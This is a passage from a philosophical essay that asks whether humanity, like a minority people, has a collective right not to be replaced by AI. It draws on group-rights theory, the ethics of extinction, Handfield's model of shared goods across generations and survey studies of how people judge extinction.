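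A duty to have children would be an extreme internal restriction, since it would take over a person's body and many years of their life. Réaume thought that making reluctant members speak a minority's language was too heavy a burden, and pregnancy is a much heavier one. Preda's objection about Irish speakers also applies, because if all living humans jointly hold the claim, their duty to reproduce would be owed to themselves.

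Defenders of the claim might settle for a weaker duty that falls on humanity as a whole and binds nobody in particular. Nobody has to do anything extra to meet this duty while enough people want children anyway, but it becomes demanding when too few do, which is when it is needed. If only one fertile couple remained and they did not want a child, the whole burden would fall on them, and few people would think that anyone could rightly force them to have one.

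Governments can encourage people to have children without compelling them, for example by paying for childcare and fertility treatment or making it easier for parents to work part-time. Such policies, like Taylor's, aim to create future members, but they are easier to defend because people who want no children lose only some money in tax.

### Free choice and economic pressure

People can also have fewer children than they want. In a 14-country survey reported by the UN Population Fund in 2025, 39 per cent of respondents said that money had limited, or would limit, the size of their family. Nobody had coerced them in the ordinary sense, but it would be odd to say that they chose a smaller next generation in the same way as people who never wanted children.

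Kymlicka's theory suggests how to distinguish these cases, because it separates disadvantages people did not choose from the results of their own preferences. In parts of north-west Wales, young Welsh speakers have moved away because buyers of second homes pushed house prices beyond local wages. Some would have left anyway for work or adventure, but those who would have stayed if they could afford a house did not reject the language. Councils can now charge a large extra tax on second homes, partly to protect such communities.

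Under this test, not every economic change that makes a way of life harder is wrong. Habermas notes that modernisation crushed many older ways of life, including those of rural labourers, and that not all of them found committed defenders. Every choice means giving something up, and the makers of a better loom do not owe hand weavers a permanent living. A complaint is stronger only if, at a minimum, many people would choose differently without the pressure and somebody could relieve it without unreasonable sacrifice.

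Suppose AI systems did most paid work and their owners kept nearly all the income. If couples then decided against having children because they could not afford a second bedroom, the fall in births would be little evidence of whether they accepted the end of humanity. The owners and the government could remove that obstacle by sharing the income. The fall would be better evidence if people had plenty of money and room and still preferred an evening with an AI companion to bringing up a child. An intermediate case is a company that designs its AI companions to keep lonely customers from meeting anyone else. Its customers would be under no economic pressure, but their choice would not be entirely free.

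### Why outsiders' duties survive

A duty on outsiders avoids most of these problems. A duty on developers not to destroy the conditions in which people can raise children does not require anyone to become a parent, and each generation keeps the freedom that Habermas wanted to protect. The duty requires only that others let people decide whether to have descendants, so it does not depend on proving that humans would be worse off without them.

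Kymlicka's distinction is hard to apply to humanity, however. A minority has a larger society around it, but humanity's only outsiders would be the AI systems, and the people building them are members of the group. So the distinction has to be between declining to continue the group oneself and preventing others from continuing it. A woman who decides against having children only declines to continue it, while an engineer who builds systems that will take over the land and incomes other families need prevents others from doing so. Being human gives the engineer no special permission to do this, just as being Welsh does not entitle a landlord to evict everyone from a Welsh village.

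This right is narrower than the one the argument was meant to establish. It does not forbid non-violent replacement when everyone freely chooses to have no children and nobody takes away the option of having them. The argument's third premise is that replacement would violate humanity's right even if it violated no individual's rights. At least in this case, that premise looks false unless one accepts the corporate conception and denies that a generation can waive the claim. The right would still apply wherever some people wanted to go on. For example, if the inhabitants of one valley were still having children after everyone else had stopped, whoever controlled the AI systems upstream would have a duty to leave them enough water.

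## Does a group's survival matter apart from its members?

If everyone alive freely chose to have no children, only humanity itself could have a complaint. In *Rights and Goods* (1984), the philosopher Virginia Held wrote that people have obligations to humanity collectively "to bring about its continued existence", and that humanity has a matching collective right. Her view is very close to the conclusion of the argument from peoples, though she was not writing about AI. Michael Hartney's *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991) quotes the passage and disputes that groups have moral rights at all.

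### The objection from value-individualism

Hartney starts from value-individualism. On this view, a choir is worth having only because people enjoy singing in it or listening to it. If the singers would all rather play football and nobody comes to the concerts, they lose nothing by disbanding.

Hartney was mainly concerned with minorities in Canada, but his premise leads to an objection to any right against replacement:

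1. Only the lives of individuals have ultimate value.
2. So the end of a group matters only if it makes somebody's life shorter or worse.
3. Non-violent replacement makes nobody's life shorter or worse.
4. Nobody can wrong a person or a group without making somebody's life shorter or worse.
5. So non-violent replacement wrongs nobody.

Hartney also warns against comparing the end of a group with the death of a person, as the UN General Assembly did in 1946 when it likened genocide to homicide. A group can end because its members die or because they stop belonging to it, and these are morally very different. Non-violent replacement fits neither description well. The members die at the age when they would have died anyway, and the group ends because nobody new joins.

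Step 2 is weak because someone can believe that only individual lives have ultimate value and still think that a world with more good lives is better. On that view, extinction is a huge loss even if nobody dies early. But the lives that never happen belong to nobody, so it is hard to see whom the loss would wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that possible future people may have claims to exist, though these need not be as strong as an existing person's claim to help. They draw on Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Even if they are right, these claims would belong to possible individuals, not to humanity, and possible AI minds with good lives could presumably have them too.

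Hartney, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives ultimate value only to the "lives of individual human beings". Taken literally, this would mean that AI lives have no ultimate value and that replacing humanity with AI would leave a world without ultimate value. But a defender of humanity shouldn't rely on this wording, since Hartney was comparing people with groups, not with machines. List and Pettit's version of value-individualism includes non-human sentient beings.

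Unlike Hartney, List and Pettit think groups can have rights as long as those rights benefit individuals, and Newman holds a similar view. On their view, humanity could have a right to continue, but only if someone gained from it. A defender of this right then has to say who gains if everyone alive is content to let humanity end.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar result in 2017 from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Each person can object only to what a principle would do to them. Finneron-Burns considered four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would cause them psychological trauma. Only the last two give anyone a personal objection. People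 who are never born cannot object, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any particular person. A contractualist could therefore object to non-violent replacement only if living through it was distressing or damaging.

### How people judge extinction without killing

If people dislike the idea of extinction only because of the killing, they should mind it much less when nobody dies. To study how people judge extinction, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison and asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves far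 more deaths, so anyone who thinks the second is greater must care about something besides the number of deaths. The researchers describe such a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children. A third reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

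| Version | British sample | US sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killing | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample 855, divided among the five versions. Among Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions, 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the version with killing, and 77 per cent did in the version with a very good future.

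The sterilisation version is the closest to non-violent replacement, since the last humans would grow old naturally. In Britain it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that concern for the victims had been masking a concern for whether humanity continues. But the American increase was smaller and not statistically significant, and even in Britain slightly more than half still thought the step to 80 per cent was worse. The infertility was also an involuntary disaster.

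These participants do not seem to have been thinking mainly about extra happy lives. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 people in a separate American survey whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint, although 78 per cent of them thought extinction would be bad.

A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026), found similar opinions in the United States and China. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 per cent of respondents said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who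 died. Most respondents imagined a violent catastrophe, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even if it were painless.

Neither study asked about replacement by AI. The version with a very good future told participants that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost for ever, but successionists expect AI to keep and extend that knowledge. This might reassure someone who fears the loss of human progress, but it would not reassure someone who thinks we owe something to future generations of humans.

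### Value in the group itself

The most direct reply to Hartney is that some groups matter for their own sake. The legal philosopher Miodrag Jovanović defends this view, called value-collectivism, in a 2012 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Legal systems already give groups rights to self-determination and cultural protection, and he argues that these rights presuppose that a group can have value apart from what it does for its members. He limits this claim to groups that exist before the law recognises them, such as nations and religious communities, and excludes companies and trade unions.

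Humanity also existed before any law did. But Jovanović's argument is not very strong even for peoples, because the same laws make sense without value-collectivism. A state can protect a language for the sake of the people who speak it, and Margalit and Raz defend national self-determination entirely by its benefits to individuals.

Value-collectivists can appeal to cases instead. Suppose the last 300 speakers of a language switch to another and are exactly as happy as they would have been otherwise. Many people would still regret the switch. In *A good exit*, a paper on how humanity should end, Handfield suspects that such regret is about ourselves, because our own lives are poorer with fewer languages around us. That seems right about some of the regret, but it is less convincing for people who know they will never hear the language or meet anyone who speaks it.

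In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) compares two reasons for keeping humanity in existence. One is that we should make the number of happy lives as large as possible. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value, and that trying to sustain it is the fitting response to that value. He has in mind humanity's capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. He thinks we have reason to want humanity to continue in a flourishing state, not merely to survive however miserable people are.

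Frick gives a reason to continue humanity, but not to have as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns illustrates the idea in *‘Humanity’* with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can cherish and protect without wanting more Sphinxes. But she objects that humanity is more like a forest, because its members die. If respecting the value of humans doesn't commit us to making more of them, we could respect their value and still let humanity die out. If Frick means the value of something beyond individual humans, he needs to explain what that is. The forest comparison seems to help Frick more than it hurts him, though. A forester who cherishes an old wood has a reason to replace the trees that fall, but not to plant as many trees as possible.

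AI creates a harder problem for Frick, because successors might use language, reason morally and make music at least as well as we do. If humanity's final value lies in those capacities, that value could continue without humans. Frick would need to say that it belongs to our species, with its particular history, and not to any beings with the same abilities.

Handfield doubts that it matters how long a species lasts. He imagines two possible histories of humanity, one in which a population about the size of New York City's lives densely packed for a short time, and another in which a population about the size of Swindon's lasts much longer. To use invented figures, the first might have 8 million people for 1,000 years and the second 200,000 people for 40,000 years. If people live equally long in both, each history contains the same number of lives. Handfield also stipulates that each life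 in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer either history. Frick considers much the same comparison but holds that there is a reason to spread lives out over time, even if doing so does not add to their number.

Handfield supports his judgement with a point from the philosopher James Lenman. It is a tragedy when someone dies young because they miss part of the usual course of a human life, which includes a childhood and a prime. Humanity has no usual course. If it lasts for another million years, the present will look like its childhood, and if it ends next century, the present will look like its old age.

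This is an objection to the view that a longer history is better in itself, but Frick may not need that view. Handfield compares two completed histories from the outside. Someone living in the dense city in its 990th year, and wondering whether to help keep it going, is in a different position because the city already exists to be cherished. You can think that a world with fewer cathedrals would have been just as good and still see a reason to preserve the ones we have.

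Even if Frick is right that humanity has final value, it doesn't follow that humanity has a claim-right, since a great poem may also have final value and has no rights. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, suggests that only beings with a consciousness of their own can be sacred in the primary sense. A group can be sacred only derivatively, and its rights, even when they do not reduce to its members' rights, ultimately rest on the interests of individuals. Humanity has no consciousness beyond those of its individual members. A successful argument from final value would therefore show that ending humanity is wrong, or at least a great loss, without showing that it wrongs humanity.

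### What the living lose

Another reply accepts that only individual lives matter but holds that even non-violent replacement would affect those lives. Lenman argued in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002) that our dismay at imminent extinction is like that of a couple who planned to have children and find they cannot. Much of what people work for succeeds fully only if others carry it on, and the last generation loses that chance.

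Samuel Scheffler developed this idea in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), using a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Humans have become infertile, and no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody will die early, but no one will come after the people now alive. Scheffler expects that many people would lose heart. There would be little point in starting a research programme that might cure a cancer in fifty years, and even music and good food might seem emptier. He concludes that much of what we value depends on our confidence that other people will live after us, including strangers we will never meet.

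If Scheffler is right, step 3 of the objection is false, because a gentle end could still make the last people's lives much worse. Handfield thinks this is the most powerful reason we have to prolong the species, and he gives a simple model of it. Number the generations 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the last, *n*. The well-being of generation *i* is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

where p_i stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys by itself, and s_i(n) for shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Private goods might include health and pleasure. A shared good might be a just constitution that people still uphold after its founders have died.

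Suppose there are three generations, each with private goods worth 10, and each gets 2 units of shared goods from every later generation. Now suppose a fourth generation follows, living in terrible conditions with private goods worth −10.

| Generation | Three generations | Four generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| 2 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| 3 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
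| 4 | – | −10 + 0 = −10 |
| Total | 36 | 32 |

Each of the first three generations gains 2 from the existence of the fourth, but the total falls by 4. The third generation therefore has a strong reason of its own to have children, although not having them would be better overall. Handfield expects our descendants to face this conflict eventually, because the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and the universe will run short of usable energy. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Handfield avoids adding generations together, since that requires taking a position in population ethics, and assumes only that it is better for people not to exist if their lives would be bad enough.

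Humanity cannot last forever, so some generation has to be the last. Postponing the end spares one generation the loss but passes it to a later one that would not otherwise have existed. The reason to go on therefore applies mainly to the people near the end and anyone who cares about them. People alive today may have little stake in whether humanity lasts 50,000 years or 60,000.

Handfield says in a footnote that the later generations need not be human, because shared goods depend on cultural continuity, not biological species. If distant, unrelated aliens happened to produce the art we had hoped our descendants would make, it would do nothing for us, because they would not be carrying on our work. Handfield treats the end of the species and the end of its culture as the same event only because he assumes that no other species will continue our culture.

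AI systems might do that, since developers train them on what humans have written. If AI heirs followed the third generation and gave it the same 2 units, that generation would still score 12, as in the table, and nobody would have to live the fourth generation's wretched lives. Handfield suggests that a more detailed model could give less weight to heirs with a weaker connection to us. If AI heirs counted for half, two generations of them would make up for one human generation. Lenman's and Scheffler's point would then be an objection to replacement by strangers, but not by heirs who took up our projects.

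How well AI successors could stand in for human descendants depends on the project. A number theorist who hopes a conjecture will one day be settled may not mind whether a human settles it. But a doctor who has spent thirty years on a malaria vaccine needs there to be people who could catch malaria, and a woman who hopes for great-grandchildren is unlikely to accept a substitute. Shared goods can also have negative value. Handfield mentions descendants who commit vicious injustices, or who destroy the best art of the past and fill the museums with kitsch. AI successors could do the same.

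People in the non-violent story may have a complaint about losing shared goods even though they choose to have no children. Handfield does not discuss this, but his model suggests why free choices could still leave everyone worse off. One couple's decision hardly affects whether a next generation exists. A couple who decide against children get all the free evenings and lose only a tiny fraction of the shared goods that the next generation would have provided. If everyone reasons like this, humanity may end even though most people would have preferred to have children if others did too. Economists recognise the same pattern in overfishing, where each boat gains from a larger catch and all of them lose when the stock collapses.

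This is the best answer to Hartney on his own terms, since the people who lose are living individuals. It also fits Raz's collective conception, on which many interests too weak to justify a duty separately can justify one together. One person's wish to have successors could not oblige governments to make child-rearing affordable, or AI companies to leave room for human families, but the same wish in several billion people might. The resulting right would belong to those people together rather than to humanity as a separate entity. It would cease to apply if people stopped caring whether anyone came after them, unless, as Scheffler suspects, they cannot stop caring without losing much else that makes their lives worth living.

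### Sacrifices for posterity

The dead may also have a stake in humanity's survival. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that humanity would wrong its forebears by choosing to end itself, even if every living person agreed. Many of those forebears gave up their lives or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and on this view the choice would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

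Handfield's model can also accommodate this idea. If a later generation can redeem an earlier one's sacrifice, doing so gives the earlier generation a shared good and raises its score after its members have died. Whether anything can benefit or wrong the dead is an old dispute, but many people who make wills and keep deathbed promises act as if it can.

It is easier to accept that we owe past generations a debt than that this debt obliges us to keep humanity going. Soldiers who died in 1944 so that their children could live in freedom achieved their aim, and humanity ending in 2400 would not undo that. Many of those who made sacrifices also wanted their descendants to be free to run their own lives. A suffragette who went to prison for women's independence would have no obvious complaint if her great-granddaughters used it to live without children. People also don't usually owe anything in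 return for a gift they never asked for, least of all something as demanding as parenthood.

The argument is stronger against people who end humanity without everyone's agreement. An AI company that pushed human families off the land would waste what earlier people had built for them, and it could not claim that the dead had wanted it to have the freedom to do so. Successionists might answer that AI heirs would redeem the sacrifices just as well. That may be true of the sacrifices of explorers and scientists, but not of those of a miner who went down the pit so that the grandchildren could go to university.

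### Keeping what exists

Suppose a town could tear down its eighteenth-century library and build a better one. Someone who agrees that the new building would be better may still see a reason to keep the old one. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in an essay on what conservatives get right. He thought we have reason to conserve particular valuable things, not just to maximize the total value in the world. So we have some reason to refuse a replacement even when it would be more valuable.

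Handfield distinguishes two forms of this attitude. A person may want to keep the library because it is valuable and already exists, or because it is *our* library. He thinks either could apply to human languages, practices and artefacts, and to our biology.

Cohen was not writing about AI, but his view is a better reply to successionism than the others in one respect. It lets a defender of humanity admit that AI is wiser, happier and more creative, and still object to being replaced by it. Cohen thereby denies an assumption that Page and Faggella share, that no one can object if the successor is better. AI heirs also can't satisfy Cohen's reason for conservation by carrying on our projects, because what should be conserved is humanity itself, not its products. Frick could use the same idea to explain why humanity's final value would not simply pass to successors with the same capacities.

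Cohen accepted that other reasons can outweigh this reason. Handfield expects they will in the far future, when any further human lives would be wretched. He also gives a thought experiment suggesting that this reason may carry little weight once people are gone. A meteorite is about to kill everyone. In one version, it also destroys all cultural artefacts. In the other, one person first gets a painful kick in the shins, and the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some years with nobody to see them. Handfield finds it very hard to believe that saving the paintings is worth the kick.

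The test does less damage to the case for conserving humanity than to the case for conserving paintings, because as long as humanity exists, there are people to enjoy it. The test may not matter much for replacement either, because AI systems might admire the Uffizi too. The larger difficulty is that Cohen's reason for conserving something is not a duty owed to that thing. If the town demolished the old library, the people who love it might have a complaint, but the library would not. Anyone who wants to turn Cohen's reason into a right held by humanity itself has to show that humanity, unlike a library, can be owed a duty.

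## Is humanity the kind of group that can hold such a right?

Humanity is a better candidate for group rights than a library, which has none on any theory, because humanity consists of people. But a bus queue also consists of people, and hardly anyone thinks it has rights as a group. Theorists disagree about what else a group needs, and humanity meets some of their criteria but not others.

### Nobody speaks for humanity

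French, List and Pettit, and Preda all hold that a group must be able to form intentions or make decisions before it can have rights. Humanity has no procedure for doing so. The closest it has is the UN General Assembly, where 193 governments have one vote each, so Tuvalu, with 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. The UN may well be a group agent, but its members are states rather than individual people.

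Agency theories therefore exclude humanity, but they also exclude scattered peoples such as the Kurds, which is a reason to doubt them. It would also be odd if humanity gained a right to exist when a world parliament first met and lost it when the parliament broke up. Humanity's lack of a decision procedure does matter in practice, though. Tuvalu could sign a treaty that gave up some control and kept a right to withdraw, but nobody could sign one for humanity.

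### Do people identify with humanity?

Other theorists look at how a group's members see themselves. Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Marlies Galenkamp, who requires strong solidarity within the group, and Michael McDonald, who requires that members share an understanding that they have obligations to one another.

The Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries how close they felt to various groups. In the median country, 83 per cent felt close to other people in their country and 50 per cent to people all over the world. The second figure is high for a group of eight billion strangers, but the closeness is probably weaker than the solidarity Galenkamp has in mind. Closeness also isn't a very good measure of McDonald's condition, since people can accept obligations to famine victims without feeling close to them.

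Some theorists doubt that a global identity is possible, because they think every "we" needs a "they". One argument, from Hegel, is that I can see myself as a self only if someone I recognise as a self also recognises me as one. Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, replies that what is true of each person need not be true of a group, and that humans can get all the recognition they need from other humans.

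AI may give humanity a "they" to define itself against. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants in total. In one, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were increasingly taking over human jobs or that this was largely a myth. They then said which of four groups, such as immigrants or people of another religion, they would refuse to live near. Those who read that robots were taking over jobs rejected 0.38 groups on average, and the others 0.59. The last two studies suggested that thinking about robots reduced prejudice by making people feel closer to humans in general. The effects were small, and the article experiment had no group that read nothing about robots.

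Research led by Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics found that people may treat others with less care when AI seems socially and emotionally humanlike (LSE, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*). According to *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025), people who see such machines as more human may come to see other people as less human.

If both findings hold up, solidarity is a bad foundation for a right against replacement. Solidarity would be strongest when robots were visibly taking people's jobs. But in a non-violent replacement, people who had come to prefer the company of AI might care less about other humans, so the right would weaken as replacement approached.

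### A group that contains all the others

Margalit and Raz wrote their six features of an encompassing group with nations and similar groups in mind, and humanity clearly has only two of them. First, nobody has to achieve anything to be human, and second, there are too many humans for everyone to know one another. Humanity has no common culture of the kind they describe. A child grows up as a Tamil or a Finn, for example, and learns that group's cooking and manners.

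Membership in humanity also does not depend on recognition by other members. Enslaved people were fully human even when slaveholders denied it. In the groups Margalit and Raz describe, by contrast, someone whom the other members reject is at best a marginal member.

Membership of an encompassing group also shapes how people see themselves and one another. Margalit and Raz contrast this with the fiction-reading public, which has members in many countries without anyone noticing. Being human has been rather like that, because it doesn't distinguish anyone from their neighbours. But this is beginning to change, and someone who rings a bank or joins a dating site may now want to know first whether they are dealing with a human.

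So humanity is a poor example of an encompassing group, but it contains all the known ones, and its end would also end peoples such as the Tamils and the Finns. A defender could therefore appeal to the rights of all peoples together instead of a right held by humanity itself. This would protect humanity only as well as those rights protect each people, and they don't seem to forbid a people's members from freely letting it end.

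### The easiest test

On Raz's account, a group has a collective right to a public good when people's interests in that good as members of the group justify a duty, and no single member's interest is enough to justify the duty by itself. The group doesn't need a decision procedure, solidarity or a common culture.

Humanity's continuation meets the last two conditions fairly easily. If humanity continues, everyone who wants it to continue gets what they want, and no one's satisfaction reduces anyone else's. They have this interest as humans who want others to carry on their work or their families, an interest that an alien who merely found humans interesting would not share. One person's wish for successors also could not justify a demanding duty by itself.

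The remaining condition is harder, because whether people's interests justify a duty depends on how much the duty demands. A ban on all advanced AI would deprive patients of new treatments, so it would need a very strong justification. A duty to leave families enough land and income to bring up children demands much less. The right that follows most naturally is therefore limited. People now alive who want humanity to continue would jointly hold a claim-right that companies and governments not take away the means to continue it.

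If people hold the right jointly, it could also be a human right. Jones points out that a right belonging to a group as a separate entity is not plausibly a human right, because its holder is not a human being. The same would apply to a right that belonged to humanity as a separate entity.

The test is also easy to pass, which is a reason for caution. Coffee drinkers might pass it if a company were about to release a fungus that killed every coffee plant. Someone could argue for humanity's right from the example of coffee drinkers or pedestrians without mentioning peoples. Peoples add a precedent, since many lawyers and philosophers already accept that an interest in a group's continuation can be important enough to impose duties on others.

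### No outsiders until now

A nation's right of self-determination is most obviously a claim on other nations, as Jones observes, and they have the same claim in return. In *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, Jeremy Waldron allows that a community can count as an individual in relation to other groups or to the wider society, but humanity has had no other groups to deal with and no wider society around it.

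Humanity could still have a right to survive. A castaway alone on an island has a right against assault, even though it doesn't start to matter until someone else arrives. But the rights of peoples are a weaker model for humanity's right, because peoples rely on reciprocity. A state that respects its neighbours' independence can hope that they will respect its own, and it has some history to judge by. Nobody knows whether AI systems would consider themselves party to a similar bargain, or would gain anything by keeping it.

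For now, the people who might bring about replacement are human. Preda argues in *Group rights and shared interests* that a jointly held right can bind only outsiders. If so, such a right would be of little use against these people. But if one farmer poisons a village well, the other villagers can complain together, even though the farmer used to drink from it too. Engineers who threaten humanity are in the farmer's position. Companies are an easier case because a company is not a human being, so strictly speaking it is an outsider even if everyone who works there is human.

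### Nobody left afterwards

When a people ends, its members usually survive and live on in another culture, but nobody can move from humanity to another species. Margalit and Raz describe changing cultures as slow, painful and rarely complete, but possible.

Humanity's case is in some respects stronger than a minority culture's. Waldron's best reply to defenders of minority cultures is that the members' grandchildren may do just as well in another culture, but human grandchildren have no alternative to being human. Human extinction would also be harder to undo. Cornish died out as a community language around 1800, and enthusiasts revived it from old texts in the twentieth century, but if humans disappeared, they could not bring themselves back.

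Humanity's case is weaker than a people's in one respect, because much of the wrong of destroying a people is done to its survivors, who grieve in a foreign language and whose children grow up ashamed of their names. After humanity's end, nobody would be left to suffer in these ways or to demand redress. Any complaint would have to belong to people alive before the end, which is another reason to base the right on the interests of people now living.

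### Peoples that disagree

Humanity also contains thousands of peoples, and some may object to what others demand in its name. Suppose an international body restricted powerful AI everywhere to protect humanity, but a poor country wanted AI doctors for villages that had never had a doctor. Its people could say that the restriction denied their right to pursue their own development. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that humanity's good can conflict with the good of individual humans. For example, people might have to consume much less so that humanity lasts longer.

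Roshi Naidoo makes a more fundamental objection in *Strangers when we meet*, that there is "no neutral conception of humanity for us all to belong to". In *Universal Solidarity and the Particular*, Sabet (2021) considers it a legitimate concern that appeals to a universal identity may fail to give particular identities their due. European empires often claimed to act for civilisation as a whole, so people whose grandparents lived under them have reason to ask who is now speaking for humanity.

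This difference weakens the model, but less than it may seem to, because peoples have much the same problem. A people may contain smaller peoples and belong to a larger one, and any choice of which level should hold the right is partly arbitrary. Humanity at least has a fairly clear boundary, so it avoids Jennings's complaint that a people cannot decide until somebody settles who the people are.

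Margalit and Raz also suggest how to handle the conflicts. The English may like belonging to Great Britain rather than just to England, but this gives them no right to stop the Scots from leaving. A larger group's interest in its own size does not override a smaller group's right to govern itself, but serious damage to other countries' legitimate interests can limit that right. By analogy, a small country would have the right to hand its own ministries to AI systems, even if the rest of humanity disliked it, but not to build systems likely to displace everyone else.

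### What has to survive

If humanity has a right to continue, we need to define what counts as continuing. So far, "humanity" has meant the species *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns thinks this definition misses what people care about, and tests it with several cases.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but without complex language, art or science. In a variant, people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. In Hell on Earth, everyone's life is wretched, perhaps because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. In the last case, people have uploaded their minds to machines, or conscious AI has replaced humans, and culture and science flourish though no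 human bodies remain.

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and so has ended in all four cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity much more broadly, as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Whether humanity still exists therefore depends on which definition one uses.

| Case | *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom's definition | Finneron-Burns's definition |
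| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last Man Standing | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Stupid Virus | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uploads or conscious AI | No | Yes | No |

Bostrom would still call it an existential catastrophe if a small population barely survived in misery, because humanity can be ruined without going extinct.

That seems a better description of Hell on Earth than Finneron-Burns's, at least when the question is who holds a right. Rohingya refugees in the camps of Bangladesh have little chance to flourish, but they are still Rohingya, and their people's claims are as strong as ever. If humanity ceased to exist whenever human life became wretched enough, a world tyrant could extinguish its rights by making everyone miserable. Finneron-Burns was explaining what people value about humanity, so her conditions work better as a description of what the right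 should protect than of who holds it. The human species, or its living members jointly, would hold a right to continue in a condition where people can think for themselves and live well. A benevolent AI that kept a few thousand humans comfortable but too mentally limited to read would violate that right.

### If AI counted as humanity

Bostrom sees no reason to think the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth valuing. He thinks it might be very desirable for us to become something other than *Homo sapiens*, depending on what we became. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we create new kinds of moral agents, he would count them as part of humanity.

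A brilliant AI with no grasp of right and wrong could satisfy Bostrom's definition, because it would be intelligent life from Earth, but it would not satisfy Ord's. Under either definition, humanity could survive being replaced by the right sort of AI. Finneron-Burns remarks that such thinkers don't really seem concerned about humans, only about what humans have or can do. If they are right, she suggests, it might make more sense to prepare good successors than to delay our extinction.

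A definition can't settle this dispute. Suppose the directors of a village school close it and give its name and books to an excellent new school in the city. They can truthfully say that the school continues, but the villagers wanted a school for their own children. If humanity's right rests on what living people want to continue, what matters is whether AI successors would preserve it, whatever we call them.

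This also helps Finneron-Burns with a problem she raises. Anyone who includes human bodies in the definition has to explain why bodies matter when machines can do everything that humans do. She borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Who writes the symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. On the interest theory, a right can rest on what matters to its holders, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe.

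### Copies and heirs

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose a successor that would "preserve and hand down" humanity's value. They imagine a slow threat, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that leaves time to build humanoid robots before the last humans die. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her sick daughter's manner well enough to take the girl's place if she dies.

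Some of the robots would copy particular people. They would learn those people's voices, tastes and affections, and receive their memories as stories, images and sounds. Other robots would have general knowledge and the experiences of exemplary humans. There would be too few robots to copy everyone, and people would disagree about whom to copy and which traits to pass on, so Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning algorithm choose. They admit that a vote is easier to defend, but suggest that people could vote to rely on the algorithm.

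Lavazza and Vilaça don't assume that the robots would be conscious. Robots that weren't conscious would preserve only part of humanity's value, although they might later restart biological life and guide it towards beings like us. Lavazza and Vilaça also see sentient beings as the main source of value, which commits them to trying to prevent human extinction. Their proposal is therefore a fallback for when extinction can't be prevented, and a poor argument for replacing a humanity that could have survived.

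The selection of traits also makes the robots unlike a people's next generation. Parents pass on what they can, including bad tempers, and their children decide what to keep. In this plan, an algorithm makes many of those decisions in advance, leaving out antisocial tendencies as far as possible. The resulting society might be kinder than ours, but humanity's last members and their software would have chosen which human traits it inherited.

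### How a people stays the same

Peoples change a great deal without ending. In *On Redefining the Nation* (2000), Michel Seymour contrasts two definitions of a nation. The French historian Ernest Renan defined it as a "daily plebiscite", which exists because its members keep choosing to belong to it. The ethnic definition requires members to share a language, history, culture and, above all, ancestry.

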